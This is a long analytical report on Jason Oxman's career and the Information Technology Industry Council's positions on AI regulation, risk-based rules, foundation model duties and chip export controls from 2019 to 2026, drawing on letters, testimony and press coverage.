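# Jason Oxman, the Information Technology Industry Council and AI policy, 2019 to 2026

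## Oxman's earlier career and the move to ITI in 2019

Jason Oxman is president and chief executive of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a Washington trade association that technology companies fund to lobby governments on their behalf. He took over in early 2019, after about twenty years in telecommunications policy, public relations and other trade associations. He has since presented ITI members' positions on artificial intelligence (AI) to Congress in letters and testimony.

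ITI began in Chicago in 1916 as the National Association of Office Appliance Manufacturers and took its present name in 1994, according to Digital Transactions' *Oxman Will Leave the ETA to Head up the Information Technology Industry*. It had about 70 members when it hired Oxman, including Apple, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft, according to *ITI chooses another tech association leader as CEO* (Bryant, 2019). Nextgov's *Tech Industry Group Names New Leader* also lists Google, Oracle, Samsung, Mastercard and Visa. Oxman (2026) told a House subcommittee in April that ITI had 80 members. They include both companies that sell chips and companies that buy them, so they do not automatically agree on a given bill.

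### How ITI reaches and voices a position

Membership dues provide most of ITI's funding. Its revenue rose from $15.0 million in fiscal 2018 to $22.2 million in fiscal 2024, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Information Technology Industry Council Ltd*. Dues made up $17.3 million of the 2024 total, according to Association Insight's *Information Technology Industry Council*. The consulting firm Accenture listed its ITI dues as $250,000 in its *Fiscal Year 2024 U.S. Trade Association 501(c)(6) Memberships* and attributed about 18% of that to lobbying.

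Members also govern ITI. The filings show no pay for its directors, and at least some directors run public policy for member companies. Brian Huseman, who chaired the committee that chose Oxman, was then Amazon's vice president of public policy and vice chair of ITI's board.

Two statements describe how ITI's members settle a position. In 2018 Dean Garfield, Oxman's predecessor, told member companies that ITI's policy was "one company, one vote", according to emails obtained for Nextgov's *Tech Industry Group Dissolves Public Sector Division* (2018). In a letter to congressional leaders that Oxman signed, ITI (2025) described itself as "consensus-driven" and said the letter gave the members' collective opinion and "not the position of any one company".

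ITI can take a consensus position without every member's agreement. In September 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI developer and the maker of the Claude models, left ITI because the association was trying to keep three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment out of the annual defence bill, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic supported all three. An ITI spokesperson told Axios that the company had left over a "broad consensus position" of the membership. Anthropic's objection did not block the position, and it is unclear how many objections would.

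Once ITI has a position, it writes to Congress, answers agencies' requests for comment, publishes principles and sends officers, not always Oxman, to testify. In June 2026 Mike Flynn, a senior vice president, addressed the Senate Banking Committee for the 80 companies (Flynn, 2026, *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*). ITI also uses softer methods. A House disclosure filed for the ITI Institute (2026) covers a three-day educational trip to Austin, Texas, in May 2026, under the heading "Building the American Tech Stack". The list of congressional staff includes people from the Foreign Affairs and the Energy and Commerce committees.

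This limits what anyone can infer about Oxman's own views. A letter signed by Oxman is good evidence of what most of ITI's members would accept, but one can learn little from it about what Oxman would say if the members had no stake in the answer. Better evidence of that has to come from a document written before Oxman worked for trade associations.

### From the FCC to the payments industry

Oxman started out as a radio reporter and anchor. A 2006 report in the trade magazine TWICE lists a bachelor's degree from Amherst College, a law degree and a master's in mass communication from Boston University, and a clerkship at the Maine Supreme Judicial Court. He then worked at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the U.S. agency that regulates telephone, broadcast and cable companies.

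Oxman (1999) wrote *The FCC and the Unregulation of the Internet* while he was counsel for advanced communications at the FCC. The paper sets out a theory of how government should treat a new technology. It carries a disclaimer that its views are the author's and not necessarily the FCC's, which makes it unusually direct evidence of Oxman's own thinking at the time.

The argument starts with the Computer Inquiry, a proceeding the FCC opened in 1966 to decide whether companies selling data processing over telephone lines should come under the rules for telephone companies. In 1971 the FCC decided that they should not. It later exempted such services from the access charges that long-distance carriers paid, which helped keep dial-up internet cheap. It continued to regulate the telephone network but not the services that ran over it, a result Oxman called "unregulation".

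From these three decades Oxman drew three lessons for the FCC:

- It should not automatically apply old rules to new technologies.
- Where an internet service replaces an older one, it should start by loosening the old rules and leave the new service alone.
- It should watch for anticompetitive behaviour, but keep any response to the minimum necessary and make sure that the benefits outweigh the costs.

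In the third lesson, Oxman wrote that the FCC should avoid regulating on "speculation of a potential future problem". If a bottleneck did appear, he wrote, the agency could deal with that bottleneck instead of putting duties on a whole industry.

The paper also supported some regulation. Oxman gave much of the credit for the internet's growth to FCC rules that had made telephone companies open their network and let customers plug in their own equipment, including modems. Oxman also called FCC oversight "crucial" where companies with market power might abuse it. When the paper came out, Computerworld reported both its praise for deregulation and its call for a "watchful eye".

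After the FCC, Oxman held senior posts at Covad Communications, a broadband company, and at COMPTEL/ALTS, a trade association for telephone companies that competed with the old local monopolies. American Banker's *Jason Oxman leaving ETA for tech council CEO role* lists the posts as vice president of a Silicon Valley technology company and general counsel of a trade association, but does not name the employers. By 2006 Oxman was managing director of Law Media Group, a public affairs firm that advised Fortune 100 companies. On 27 November 2006 he became vice president for communications at the Consumer Electronics Association, the group behind the annual CES trade show. He rose to senior vice president of industry affairs at the association, which has since been renamed the Consumer Technology Association.

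According to Leadership Connect, Oxman became chief executive of the Electronic Transactions Association (ETA), the payments industry's trade group, in May 2012. Most of its members then were merchant acquirers, the firms that sign up shops to take card payments and handle the transactions. Digital Transactions, a trade publication, credited Oxman with turning ETA into a broader association concerned with new payment technology and the legal questions around it. By early 2019, ETA had about 500 member companies. In a farewell statement, ETA's chairman, Kevin Jones, said Oxman had "doubled the size of the organization".

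Much of the work at ETA involved resisting regulation. In 2015 the association led the creation of payments caucuses in the House and the Senate, hoping to slow what it saw as a growing number of rules. In testimony to Congress in 2018, Oxman warned that Operation Choke Point had left lingering threats to the payments industry. That Obama administration initiative, which had already been shut down, had gone after fraudulent merchants by suing the companies that processed their payments. Oxman also asked for a limited national bank charter for financial-technology firms. National rules later became one of ITI's main themes on AI as well, though ITI had begun moving in that direction before Oxman arrived.

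### The appointment and the reorganisation before it

ITI announced on 24 January 2019 that Oxman would take over from Garfield at the end of February. Garfield, who had led ITI since 2009, had said in November that he was leaving, and Netflix confirmed that he would run its global public policy. A committee of ITI members had searched for a successor for months with the recruitment firm Heidrick & Struggles. Huseman, who headed the committee, praised Oxman's "collaborative and pragmatic leadership" at ETA. Oxman's statement, as Nextgov printed it, promised to "grow [ITI's] influential voice" in the United States and abroad, but did not mention AI.

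Although the two jobs had similar titles, Oxman went from an association with many members, each with a small stake, to one with few members, largely very large companies with their own lobbying offices. Bryant put ETA's revenue at $7.2 million from about 500 companies and ITI's at $14 million from about 70, an average of roughly $14,000 a company at ETA and $200,000 at ITI. These averages are only a rough guide to what members paid, because both associations also had income other than dues.

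Nextgov also wrote that the appointment followed "a strategy change late last year", which concerned selling technology to government. In 2013 ITI had hired four senior people from a rival association, TechAmerica, to start a public-sector arm called the IT Alliance for Public Sector. Federal News Network covered the launch, and TechAmerica's lawsuit ended in a settlement a year later. In October 2018 ITI dissolved the arm into the parent body, and Trey Hodgkins, who had led it since the start, prepared to leave. In emails that Nextgov obtained, Garfield argued that two brands confused people and that a merger would put more staff on the work, even if "not everyone will start with the substantive depth".

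Washington Technology's *FBI CIO joins tech lobbying group* (2019) described the 2018 move less generously, as ITI pulling back from federal contracting policy. The article also reported that ITI, now under Oxman, had hired Gordon Bitko, the FBI's chief information officer, to lead a renewed public-sector team. ITI had insisted throughout that the work remained a priority, but it probably did lose something in the year between folding up its public-sector division and hiring a new leader. The reorganisation had no visible connection with AI, and it happened before Oxman arrived.

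ITI's lobbying in those months included contracting and privacy law. Trade policy also came up throughout its AI papers. ITI objected to governments that made companies hand over technology, source code or encryption keys as a condition of doing business. It wanted trade agreements to protect intellectual property in AI, and it opposed technical standards that worked as trade barriers or served a single country's industry.

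### What ITI had said about AI under Garfield

ITI published its first set of AI policy principles on 24 October 2017, after what Garfield called a yearlong collaboration among the member companies. IBM, Microsoft, AMD and NCR issued supporting statements, according to Nextgov's *Tech Industry Group Releases Artificial Intelligence Policy Guide* (2017). Garfield told Axios, for *Tech companies pledge to use artificial intelligence responsibly*, that the industry had learned painful lessons by staying out of earlier debates about technology and now recognised that public attitudes would affect how freely companies could innovate. The article also said that the companies hoped to stave off regulation by showing that they could police themselves.

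In part of the document, the companies promised to test for harmful bias and, as Digital Watch's *Tech industry groups adopts AI policy principles* summarised it, to build in safeguards so that humans could control AI systems. They also promised to help find a "reasonable accountability framework" for cases where a machine's decision replaces a person's and somebody has to be liable.

In the other part, ITI asked governments to fund long-term research and to leave source code and proprietary algorithms alone. It also asked them to review existing laws and "use caution before adopting new laws, regulations, or taxes" that might impede AI, as quoted in Associations Now's *Tech Lobby Group's AI Principles* (2017). Where governments did legislate, ITI wanted the rules to fit the particular application, according to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy. Altiorem's summary of the document, *AI policy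 principles*, has a similar line about the industry's own work, that AI solutions must suit the risks of "the specific context in which a particular system operates". ITI had therefore already outlined the idea of regulating AI by its uses, which it pressed hard under Oxman.

Critics objected to the lack of enforcement. Patrick Lin, who directed an ethics group at California Polytechnic State University, called self-regulation "letting the fox guard the henhouse" and pointed out that nothing would happen to a company that broke its promises. Flood (2017), in *Washington told ‘No AI regulation’ by big IT vendors*, thought the call for restraint seemed out of place when people were worried about technology's part in recent elections. Lin's objection is hard to answer from contemporary reports of the principles, because the promises were voluntary and ITI was asking governments to be slow to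 write binding rules.

ITI (2018) gave a fuller statement a year later, when federal officials asked for views on the national AI research plan. Its reply of 26 October, signed by John Miller, its vice president for policy, repeated its 2017 position on new laws almost word for word. ITI asked for more federal research money, including for work on the safety, fairness and accountability of AI systems, and for freer access to government data. It wanted voluntary, industry-led standards, with companies attesting to their own compliance, and it wanted governments to limit mandatory requirements. But it conceded that standards should not replace writing or updating national laws on AI.

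ITI mentioned China once in the reply, warning that the country might pass the United States in spending on AI research and development by the end of 2018. It concluded that Washington should invest more and work with like-minded nations. ITI did not mention export controls, the rules that require a licence to send listed goods such as advanced chips to certain countries or buyers.

The 2018 reply does discuss state privacy law. California had just passed a consumer privacy act, and ITI feared that other states would follow and add to what it called a "patchwork" of rules, with "a chilling effect on AI advancement". It asked for a national privacy law. Such a law would end the patchwork only if it overrode state laws, which is called preemption, though the reply does not use that word. Oxman later explicitly asked for preemption of state AI laws, urging President Trump and Congress to set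 a single national standard, as MLex reported in *Information Technology Industry Council calls for state AI law preemption, US 'standard'*.

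## ITI's case for regulating AI by its uses, 2019 to 2023

During Oxman's first five years at ITI, the association moved from the general caution of its 2017 principles to a more specific request. It asked governments to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and to set duties according to how much harm each use could do. Policymakers call this a risk-based approach. Oxman presented the case to senators in November 2023, but ITI had worked out most of it in earlier papers.

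### The papers of 2021 and 2022

ITI published its Global AI Policy Recommendations in March 2021. The public procurement association NIGP (2023) summarised them as a call for a risk-based approach, rules that address specific harms, international cooperation, and investment in research and a skilled workforce.

ITI explained its reasoning that September, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, asked for advice on a framework for managing AI risks. ITI (2021) argued that the same algorithm can pose very different risks in different applications. Its examples of harm were a factory system that malfunctions and injures a worker, and a system that denies a mortgage application because of specific attributes. A single rule for the algorithm would probably be too strict for some applications and too lax for others.

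In the same letter, ITI wrote that AI harms were "still largely undetermined" and that some AI risks could not be measured effectively. It took this as a reason not to hold back innovation. But this uncertainty also makes it harder to regulate AI by its uses, which requires knowing which uses are dangerous.

In June 2022 ITI advised a commission of jurists that was drafting an AI bill for Brazil's Senate (ITI, 2022). It wrote that lawmakers should regulate AI because its use in certain sensitive contexts can create particular risks for people, not because it is AI. For example, it said privacy safeguards would serve no purpose in a system that analyses weather-sensor data for another machine. ITI also wanted companies to adjust how they met legal requirements according to their own risk assessments, arguing that they were best placed to judge the risks and the remedies. It accepted a general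 legal duty, however, and proposed wording that would require organisations to adopt suitable policies and technical measures.

In its September 2022 transparency principles, ITI (2022) asked governments to limit transparency requirements to high-risk uses, apply them only after a system is in service, and let companies keep source code secret. It supported telling people when they are dealing with an AI system and giving them a right to challenge decisions that harm their fundamental rights.

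The 2022 principles assigned most of this work to the deployer, the organisation that decides what an AI system is for and puts it into service. The developer, which builds the system, only had to ensure that its terms of sale did not prohibit disclosure. For general-purpose AI, ITI thought the deployer of a high-risk end product was likely to be better placed than the original developer to meet any transparency requirements, because the developer would not know the final use. Oxman's statement a year later gave developers more responsibilities.

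### The NIST framework and Strayer's testimony

In January 2023, NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance on finding and managing AI risks. ITI took part in the framework's development from the start. In comments on the first draft, ITI said it had answered NIST's earlier requests for information.

In April 2023, Senators John Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn, the Democratic chair and senior Republican of the Senate's consumer protection subcommittee, sent leading technology associations questions about NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (Hickenlooper and Blackburn, 2023). They asked how the associations would put it into practice (Office of Senator John Hickenlooper, *Hickenlooper, Blackburn Call on Tech Companies to Lead Responsible AI Use*, 2023). They also asked what more NIST could do to help and how to help consumers understand and trust AI products. ITI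 replied on 1 June, describing how its members were using the framework.

Rob Strayer, ITI's executive vice president of policy, testified to the same subcommittee on 12 September. Strayer (2023) wrote in *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that the framework captured many practices that companies were "already undertaking". If so, adopting it would have required little change from those companies. In its July 2023 advice on a national AI strategy, ITI had encouraged the White House science office to explore writing the framework into federal contracts, which could have given it more force. ExecutiveGov's *ITI Releases Recommendations on National AI Strategy Development* described that advice as a call for risk management across the whole government.

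Strayer wanted Congress to pass new AI legislation only to address specific harms that existing law did not adequately cover. He warned that overly broad regulation could cede the American lead to competitors, "including authoritarian nations". He also argued that the cost of computing for AI training was falling by about 70% a year, which would make it easier for innovators to leave countries with stifling rules. But when questioned about a national privacy law and AI regulation, Strayer said "both have to be done", according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-600*.

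At that hearing, Victoria Espinel of BSA, a trade association for software companies, praised the NIST framework but said it was not enough. BSA wanted Congress to require companies in high-risk situations to run risk management programmes and carry out impact assessments, which are written examinations of the harm a system could do. This position would have bound companies more firmly than ITI's.

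### Oxman's statement of 1 November 2023

Oxman presented ITI's position at the Senate AI Insight Forum on "High Impact AI". The forum was one of a series of meetings, not committee hearings, that Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, convened with three other senators to educate their colleagues.

Several passages in the written statement match Strayer's testimony of seven weeks earlier word for word, including the sentence that limits government to "addressing critical risks in specific use cases". The statement therefore sets out ITI's agreed position, though that position resembles the one Oxman took at the FCC in 1999. The statement mainly adds more detail than Strayer's testimony gave about what should count as high-risk and who should do what.

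Oxman (2023), in *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, made three recommendations. First, Congress should regulate high-risk uses rather than entire classes of technology or sectors of the economy. Oxman proposed a baseline definition of high-risk uses as those in which an AI system's decision could cause harm or "materially impact an individual's access to goods and services", as well as other matters that pose a significant risk to fundamental human, civil and constitutional rights. This wording is loose, because almost any decision could cause some harm and Oxman did not say how likely or how serious the harm would have to be.

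For critical infrastructure, Oxman's proposal was much narrower, covering only AI systems meant to serve as safety components in managing road traffic and in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. The list left out telecommunications networks, and it would not have covered an AI tool that handled a water company's billing. It follows the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act almost word for word.

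The European proposal is probably also why Oxman asked Congress, in a footnote, to legislate on "risk" instead of "impact", the word in the forum's title. He explained that foreign AI legislation was nearing completion and that common terms would make compliance easier for companies selling in several markets.

The second recommendation was that Congress look for gaps in existing law before writing new law. It would first examine how companies were adopting the NIST framework, then ask which current statutes and regulators could deal with the remaining risks. Oxman listed copyright law, product liability, civil rights law, health privacy rules and the Federal Trade Commission Act, among others. He also wrote that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was already regulating AI in medical devices effectively, by checking that devices are safe and effective before release and requiring manufacturers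 to track them afterwards.

Third, Oxman asked Congress to divide responsibilities between developers and deployers. This division mattered more by 2023 because of foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data. Other companies can build them into many different products. ITI had published a guide to these models, *Understanding Foundation Models & The AI Value Chain*, in August. Oxman wrote that a foundation model's developer often has no concrete knowledge of how it will finally be used, while the deployer often needs documents and tools from the developer to understand and control the model.

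### How the proposal would apply to a bank

Suppose a bank licenses a foundation model and uses it to help decide who gets a loan. Under Oxman's definition, this would be a high-risk use because it affects people's access to a service. The bank would have no special duties when using the same model to draft routine emails. Neither the model nor the banking sector would count as high-risk.

| Firm | What it controls or knows | What ITI expected of it |
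|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Training data, testing and validation | Manage model-level risks; document capabilities and limits; give the bank that information |
| Bank, as deployer | The purpose of the system, its customers and its lending decisions | Assess and document the risks of using the model in lending; tell applicants that AI plays a significant part |

The last duty comes from the 2022 transparency principles and Strayer's testimony, and the rest come from Oxman's statement. Courtney Lang, ITI's vice president for trust, data and technology policy, gave a similar example about a cybersecurity company two weeks later. In *Leveraging AI to Enhance American Communications*, Lang (2023) added that the developer should pass on the risks it had found and the steps it had taken against them. The deployer could then adapt the model, decide whether to use it and carry out its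 own risk or impact assessment.

Oxman pointed to existing rules in the Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management, or SR 11-7, from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. Banks and their supervisors used it to judge how well a bank managed the risks of relying on its models. Oxman wrote that financial firms using AI for predictive modelling could align their practices with the guidance. A system that predicts whether a borrower will repay is one example of such modelling.

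SR 11-7 would not be enough here, since a model can predict repayment well and still treat some applicants unfairly. For bias, Oxman cited Title VII of the Civil Rights Act "and related laws", but Title VII covers employment. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which the statement does not name, bans discrimination in lending. The Federal Trade Commission Act could apply to the developer if the developer misled the bank about what the model could do.

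This example supports much of Oxman's argument. Banks were already supervised and subject to anti-discrimination law, and a bank knows things about its loans that the developer cannot know. Espinel used almost the same example at the September hearing, saying that only the bank would know whether its lending had disproportionately harmed one part of the community. But she drew a stronger conclusion, that the law should place obligations on both the bank and the developer.

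Oxman did not say what should happen if the unfairness came from training data the bank had never seen. He wrote about which firm was "best positioned" to manage each risk, but not about which would be liable if no firm did.

The division into two roles is also too simple for many products. A financial software company might adapt the foundation model and sell the result to the bank, doing some of the work of both a developer and a deployer. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) added separate guidance for companies that adapt models, host them or build applications on them. ITI knew there were more than two roles, since its 2022 paper included a chart with system integrators, data providers and auditors.

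### Does the risk lie only in the use?

The case for regulating by use is strong for everyday products. Strayer told senators that predictive text in an email needs less risk management than the highest-risk uses. The case is much weaker for a general-purpose model with dangerous capabilities that its developer never intended anyone to use.

Someone who downloads an open model to get help with a biological weapon is arguably its deployer under Oxman's definition, and will not do a risk assessment. The developer may be the only company able to reduce the danger in advance, by testing what the model can do and building in safeguards. ITI gave the developer's ignorance of the final use as a reason to put duties on deployers, but in this case it is a reason for the developer to test the model before release.

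Sam Gregory, who spoke for the human rights organisation WITNESS at the September hearing, made a related criticism of risk-based regulation. In written testimony to the U.S. Senate, Gregory argued that it gives private companies a lot of responsibility and may leave gaps that hurt the consumers already most at risk. ITI's advice to Brazil, that companies should adjust compliance to their own assessments, is open to this objection. Gregory wanted responsibility to extend from foundation models to developers and deployers, with mandatory documentation, pre-release testing and third-party audits. Gregory's main concern was deepfakes and cloned voices, not weapons, but the reasoning is similar, because criminals can exploit a voice-cloning tool that works exactly as its maker intended.

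ITI had a partial answer to the problem of malicious users. When Senator Hickenlooper asked how to hold them accountable, Strayer pointed to law enforcement and existing laws. He added that good risk management would make models harder to compromise and manipulate. Developers have to provide much of that protection.

Oxman also implicitly conceded that not all of the danger lies in how AI is used, because his statement made developers responsible for "model-level risks". He did not define these risks or say whether the law should require developers to manage them when no high-risk use is in view. His first recommendation suggests that it should not. His FDA example suggests that it should, since the agency checks devices before they can be sold and Oxman praised the result, but he did not propose a comparable check for foundation models.

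The statement does not mention catastrophic risks such as AI helping to make weapons, carrying out large cyberattacks or escaping human control. The closest it comes is the infrastructure passage, which warns that a failure could endanger "the life and health of persons at large scale". The omission is partly because the senators had asked about high-impact uses, the forum's topic.

Two weeks later Lang did address the regulation of models themselves, in House testimony on President Biden's new executive order on AI. The order placed reporting duties on developers of "dual-use foundation models", which it identified partly by the computing power used to train them. Lang doubted that computing power necessarily indicated risk and asked the Commerce Department to spell out which risks the duties were meant to address. She also asked how the government would protect the sensitive information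 it collected. These are reasonable questions, since a smaller model can be dangerous too. But they are objections to one way of identifying dangerous models, and Lang did not suggest a better one.

The omission soon became harder to keep up. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, included duties for developers of general-purpose models whatever the use, so a US law that copied only the Act's terms for high-risk AI would have been much narrower. In the United States, NIST's AI Safety Institute wrote voluntary guidance for developers on deliberate misuse of their models. Conrad Stosz, an official at the institute, said at an ITI webinar that the guidance covered "more speculative and emerging national security risks", including biological ones, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. MeriTalk also reported that ITI itself later released an AI Accountability Framework, with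 steps for developers and deployers that extended to frontier models, the most capable of their time.

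## Chips, exports and competition with China, 2024 to 2026

From late 2024 Oxman and ITI also joined the debate over which countries should be able to buy American AI chips. They wanted the United States to stay ahead by selling its AI technology widely abroad and investing more at home. They thought export controls should cover only a few well-defined dangers, and that the government should have enough staff to enforce them. This resembles ITI's case for regulating AI by its uses, because in both cases ITI wanted the government to target particular harms and leave the rest of the market alone.

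ITI wants to sell what it calls the "AI technology stack". Flynn told the Senate that its layers are infrastructure (chips, data centres and energy), data, model development and operations, and applications, with governance and security spanning all four. ITI treats the layers as interdependent, so it worries that countries buying Chinese chips will end up with Chinese models too.

### The letters against the AI diffusion rule

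The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In late 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, was preparing a rule for the whole world. It published the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) describes three groups of countries:

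- The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, faced effectively no restrictions.
- China and other countries under a US arms embargo remained under the existing tight controls.
- All other countries faced limits on computing power. A buyer there could get the equivalent of about 1,700 advanced chips a year without a licence. An approved data centre company could buy up to 320,000 through 2027.

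The rule also required trusted American and allied cloud companies to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power inside the first group, and less than 7% in any single country outside it. For the first time, BIS also controlled exports of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. The control covered only unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

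ITI objected before the text was public, joining the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) and three other groups in a letter to the White House on 20 December 2024, *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024). The groups wrote that country caps would alienate partners and give Chinese suppliers an opening in Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. They also doubted that anyone could enforce the caps, because exporters would have to add up worldwide sales, including those of foreign competitors, and BIS lacked the staff to run a global licensing system.

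Oxman wrote separately to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on 7 January, as Freifeld reported in *Tech group urges US to halt rule that would limit global access to AI chips*. He warned against "rushing a consequential and complex rule to completion" and asked the department to issue it as a proposal, which would have allowed public comment first. On the day the rule was published, ITI and five other associations repeated the complaint to Biden in *Export Controls Rulemaking* (2025), which the National Foreign Trade Council also signed. The letter focused on the lack of consultation and said little about what the controls should be.

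The complaint about process was fair. The December letter noted that the administration had classed the rule as "not economically significant", a label for rules with effects below $200 million. It is hard to believe that a rule covering the world trade in AI chips would have so small an effect. The fear of alienating partners also had some basis, since the 18 exempt countries did not include Poland, India or Singapore, and European Union officials had worried about access to chips.

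But the letters did not include another way to stop China from getting chips through third countries, which was a large part of the case for a global rule. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which focuses on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, made that case to Raimondo on 2 January. Its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote that China was using foreign subsidiaries and rented cloud computing to get around the controls. They acknowledged that people could reasonably disagree about the draft's complexity, but they wanted the rule issued.

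Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi thought foreign buyers wanted American chips enough to accept conditions, whereas ITI thought those buyers might go elsewhere. The two lawmakers proposed refusing advanced chips to any country with a Chinese military base, and the most capable closed models to countries that host Huawei's cloud infrastructure.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officers not to enforce it. It did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026.

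### Miller's testimony and the AI Action Plan

ITI had set out a more general position while the Biden rule was still in place. John Miller, by then ITI's general counsel, told the House Financial Services Committee on 25 February 2025 that China had stolen intellectual property and broken trade norms, but that theft alone did not explain its progress (Miller, 2025, *Written Testimony of John Miller*). He argued that efforts to "wall the U.S. off from competition with China" would therefore not solve the problem. He asked for new trade agreements, tax relief for research, continued support for chip factories and narrower reviews of investment.

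Miller attached a paper with ten recommendations on economic security, which he described as a consensus across ITI's members. He also argued that American investment abroad has security value because companies learn what their competitors are doing. This is plausible, but Chinese firms can also learn from American investors, which Miller did not discuss.

In July the White House published its AI Action Plan. In a statement included in the White House press release *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), Oxman praised the plan for supporting energy production, the use of AI in government and the export of "the full stack of American AI technologies" to partners and allies. He did not mention export controls, which the plan also covered. In the same press release, Anthropic called for "maintaining strong export controls". This difference in emphasis came more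 than a year before Anthropic left ITI over chip legislation.

### What ITI asked Congress to change in 2025

On 8 September 2025, Oxman wrote to congressional leaders to oppose the GAIN AI Act on ITI's behalf. The bill would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China and other countries of concern. He argued that it would complicate licensing and further strain the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

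The letter also addressed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to people who use controlled chips over the internet. Under the existing controls, a Chinese company that could not import a chip might still rent one in a foreign data centre. ITI wanted any such bill limited to specific concerns, such as computing power, quantum research and malicious cyber activity, and it acknowledged improvements in a version by Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden.

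ITI was more hostile to the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check where exported chips are. It predicted that Chinese chipmakers would advertise their products as "tracking-free" and that some allies would prefer them. In the letter, ITI cited "strong indications" of this but did not describe them. It asked Congress to study location checks first, an approach it said the AI Action Plan had proposed.

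The letter is less convincing on why China is building up its chip industry. It calls the surge in Chinese production "a direct reaction" to American export controls, but says in the same paragraph that China aims to remove American technology from its market and export its own stack. If so, China would probably have built the factories anyway, though perhaps more slowly, and looser controls would not help American companies regain the Chinese market for long.

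### Oxman's testimony of 15 April 2026

In January 2026, before Oxman testified to the House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade, BIS loosened its policy on China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chip exports to China and Macau with case-by-case review. In his written testimony, Oxman concentrates on the allies and developing countries where American and Chinese suppliers compete, and does not say whether American companies should sell advanced AI chips to China.

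Oxman began with the strength of US chip companies, which had more than half of the world market and took in $318 billion in 2025. These figures count American companies' sales wherever the chips are made. The United States had only 10% of the world's chip manufacturing capacity in 2022, down from 37% in 1990, while China had 21%, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's staff memo for the hearing, *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hearing* (2026). The association wants open markets but also asks for factory subsidies because the US share of manufacturing is so much smaller than its companies' share of sales.

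#### The claims about Chinese money and Huawei

Oxman told the subcommittee that China was planning to invest $142 billion in its chip industry, $67 billion more than the total support under the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. In the footnote, he cites only a December 2025 Bloomberg article headlined "China Prepares as Much as $70 Billion in Chip Sector Incentives". The $142 billion figure may add earlier Chinese funds to the new package, but the testimony does not show a calculation.

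The difference matters because Oxman's comparison implies about $75 billion of American support. China would be spending nearly twice as much if its total were $142 billion, but slightly less if it were $70 billion. A fair comparison would also need to count the same kinds of support over the same years for both countries, and the testimony does not show that Oxman's does. China's support is clearly very large, but the ratio needs a better source before anyone relies on it.

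As evidence of China's technical progress, Oxman pointed to a chip that Huawei released in 2023, made in China with a 7-nanometre-class process. (Smaller numbers generally mean newer processes that fit more transistors on a chip.) The chip shows that China had advanced despite export controls, but not that it had caught up. The committee's memo still described the country as notably deficient in making leading-edge chips.

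Oxman also said that Huawei was trying to sell AI chips in the Middle East and Southeast Asia and was already selling sensitive telecommunications systems to US partners. He cited a Politico article about Spain for the second claim. Spain's case shows that an ally will sometimes buy from Huawei despite American warnings, but it is weak evidence that export controls drive allies to Huawei, because it concerns telecommunications systems and Oxman did not connect the purchase with any American restriction in his testimony.

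During oral questioning, Chairman Gus Bilirakis asked how immediate a threat China posed to the American chip industry. Oxman called China "an existential threat", according to both Nimitz Tech (2026), a newsletter that summarises hearings, and Broadband Breakfast's *Industry Leaders Urge Congress to Boost Chip Policy to Win AI Race* (2026). He did not use the phrase in his written testimony, where he described China's industry only as "increasingly competitive". In both reports, Oxman described the threat as commercial, with Huawei and others exporting their products until the rest of the world adopts China's technology stack.

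#### Narrow controls and a larger enforcement agency

Oxman testified that allies increasingly doubt the security, privacy and reliability of American technology. He called these doubts "unfounded" but warned that export controls could reinforce them and push "the very countries that should be core customers" towards other suppliers. He asked for targeted, risk-based rules instead.

He also supported enforcement. ITI had backed a proposed $122 million budget increase for BIS in September 2025, and Congress had enacted $44 million. Oxman now supported the administration's proposal for a further $215 million, and he wanted BIS to work more closely with the intelligence agencies. His support for enforcement is a useful concession to supporters of controls, because an underfunded agency cannot catch much smuggling. It also suits exporters, because an agency with enough staff issues licences faster.

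Oxman applied the same reasoning to imports. He criticised the FCC, where he once worked, for in effect banning new foreign-made consumer routers, including those made in allied countries. He noted that China's share of American router imports had already fallen from 20.5% to 1.1% since 2019, as production moved to countries such as Vietnam.

#### Tax credits, research, trade and permits

The most urgent request concerned a tax credit for companies that build chip factories or make chipmaking equipment. In 2022 Congress had set the credit at 25% of a company's investment, and in 2025 it raised the rate to 35%, but companies had to begin construction by the end of 2026 to qualify. Oxman wanted a later deadline, because a factory takes years to plan and costs tens of billions of dollars. He also wanted the credit to cover chip design, research and essential materials. At the hearing he said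 letting the credit lapse would be "a disaster for manufacturers" and named tax policy as the most useful thing Congress could change.

Oxman asked for continued public-private research programmes and urged the Commerce Department to work closely with industry in spending the $11 billion that the CHIPS Act had set aside for research. He also asked for trade agreements that lower foreign barriers, and welcomed the administration's American AI Exports Program, which promotes sales of the AI stack. American chip companies made about three-quarters of their 2023 sales outside the United States, and he argued that this revenue pays for research and factories at home.

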